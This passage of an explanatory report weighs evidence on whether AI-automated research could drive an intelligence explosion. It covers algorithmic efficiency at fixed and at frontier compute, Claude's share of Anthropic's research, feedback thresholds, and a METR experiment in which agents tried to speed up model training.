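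### Would progress at fixed compute be slower or faster than the record suggests?

Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion start from the past rate of algorithmic progress. Forethought's 2026 notes on scale-dependent algorithms explain how this could make the forecasts too high or too low.

The case for a lower estimate uses figures from Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold when measured at the compute frontier developers used each year. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, and nearly all of that came from the transformer. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months by the first measure and about every 13 by the second. A lab with fixed compute would get only the slower progress, because its existing methods would no longer gain value from growing compute.

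The estimate could be higher because each increase in compute may open up a new set of possible ideas. If developers scale up from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP before the explosion starts, automated researchers might find many methods that would have been useless at the smaller scale. Large gains from such methods would also be easier to validate.

The lower estimate is the better starting point for a lab whose compute stopped growing today. It rests on measurements, though these were made in small models and extrapolated a long way. The higher estimate rests on the possibility that an unexplored region is rich, and it requires a large increase in compute before the explosion begins.

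Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give another reason for caution about the record. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were planning to train larger models. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only with compute they didn't have, and they couldn't have validated them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might try to get more out of small runs, as university groups already do. Past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then understate what a determined search at fixed compute could find.

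### The evidence from 2026

AI systems now do a substantial part of the research at leading companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models produced the ratings. In July, Anthropic had assessed that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

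Claude can do a large share of the work on a project without speeding it up much. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads would otherwise take 26% of the project's time, and that all tasks happen in sequence. Even if Claude finished its tasks instantly, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. If the project is waiting for a long training run, it might not go any faster.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the acceleration to continue without more compute or people, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1%, so a full point has to raise it by at least about 15%.

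The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. An increase from no benefit to a fourfold one is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

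The gap between the current 9% and the 15% threshold is less reassuring than it looks, because the threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. The same paper lists an alternative estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the current figure. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold instead. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may well be growing faster than threefold a year.

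Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a more even verdict. In his model, an explosion requires AI systems to do more kinds of research task and to produce more research per unit of inference compute. Either improvement alone eventually stalls. Across many random draws of the uncertain inputs, an explosion followed in 49%, and the efficiency of the automated researchers was the tighter constraint in 80%. He deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the 49% is closer to the chance that research labour could keep multiplying itself if validation were never a constraint.

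These results can't identify which stage would bind. The share of work that Claude leads measures labour, and Cunningham and colleagues combine people, automated researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. Companies were also adding chips throughout the period, and the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. If progress speeds up while labour and compute are both growing, we can't tell what labour would have achieved alone.

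The research organisation METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, in the kind of contest where Muon set its record. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little more progress after spending a few thousand dollars on inference and experiments combined. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Trials in such a contest take minutes, so a shortage of compute for validation can't explain why the agents stalled. The agents seem to have run out of good ideas, although their results come from a single run. For agents like these, discovery is still the binding stage, and extra copies would mostly repeat the same easy finds.
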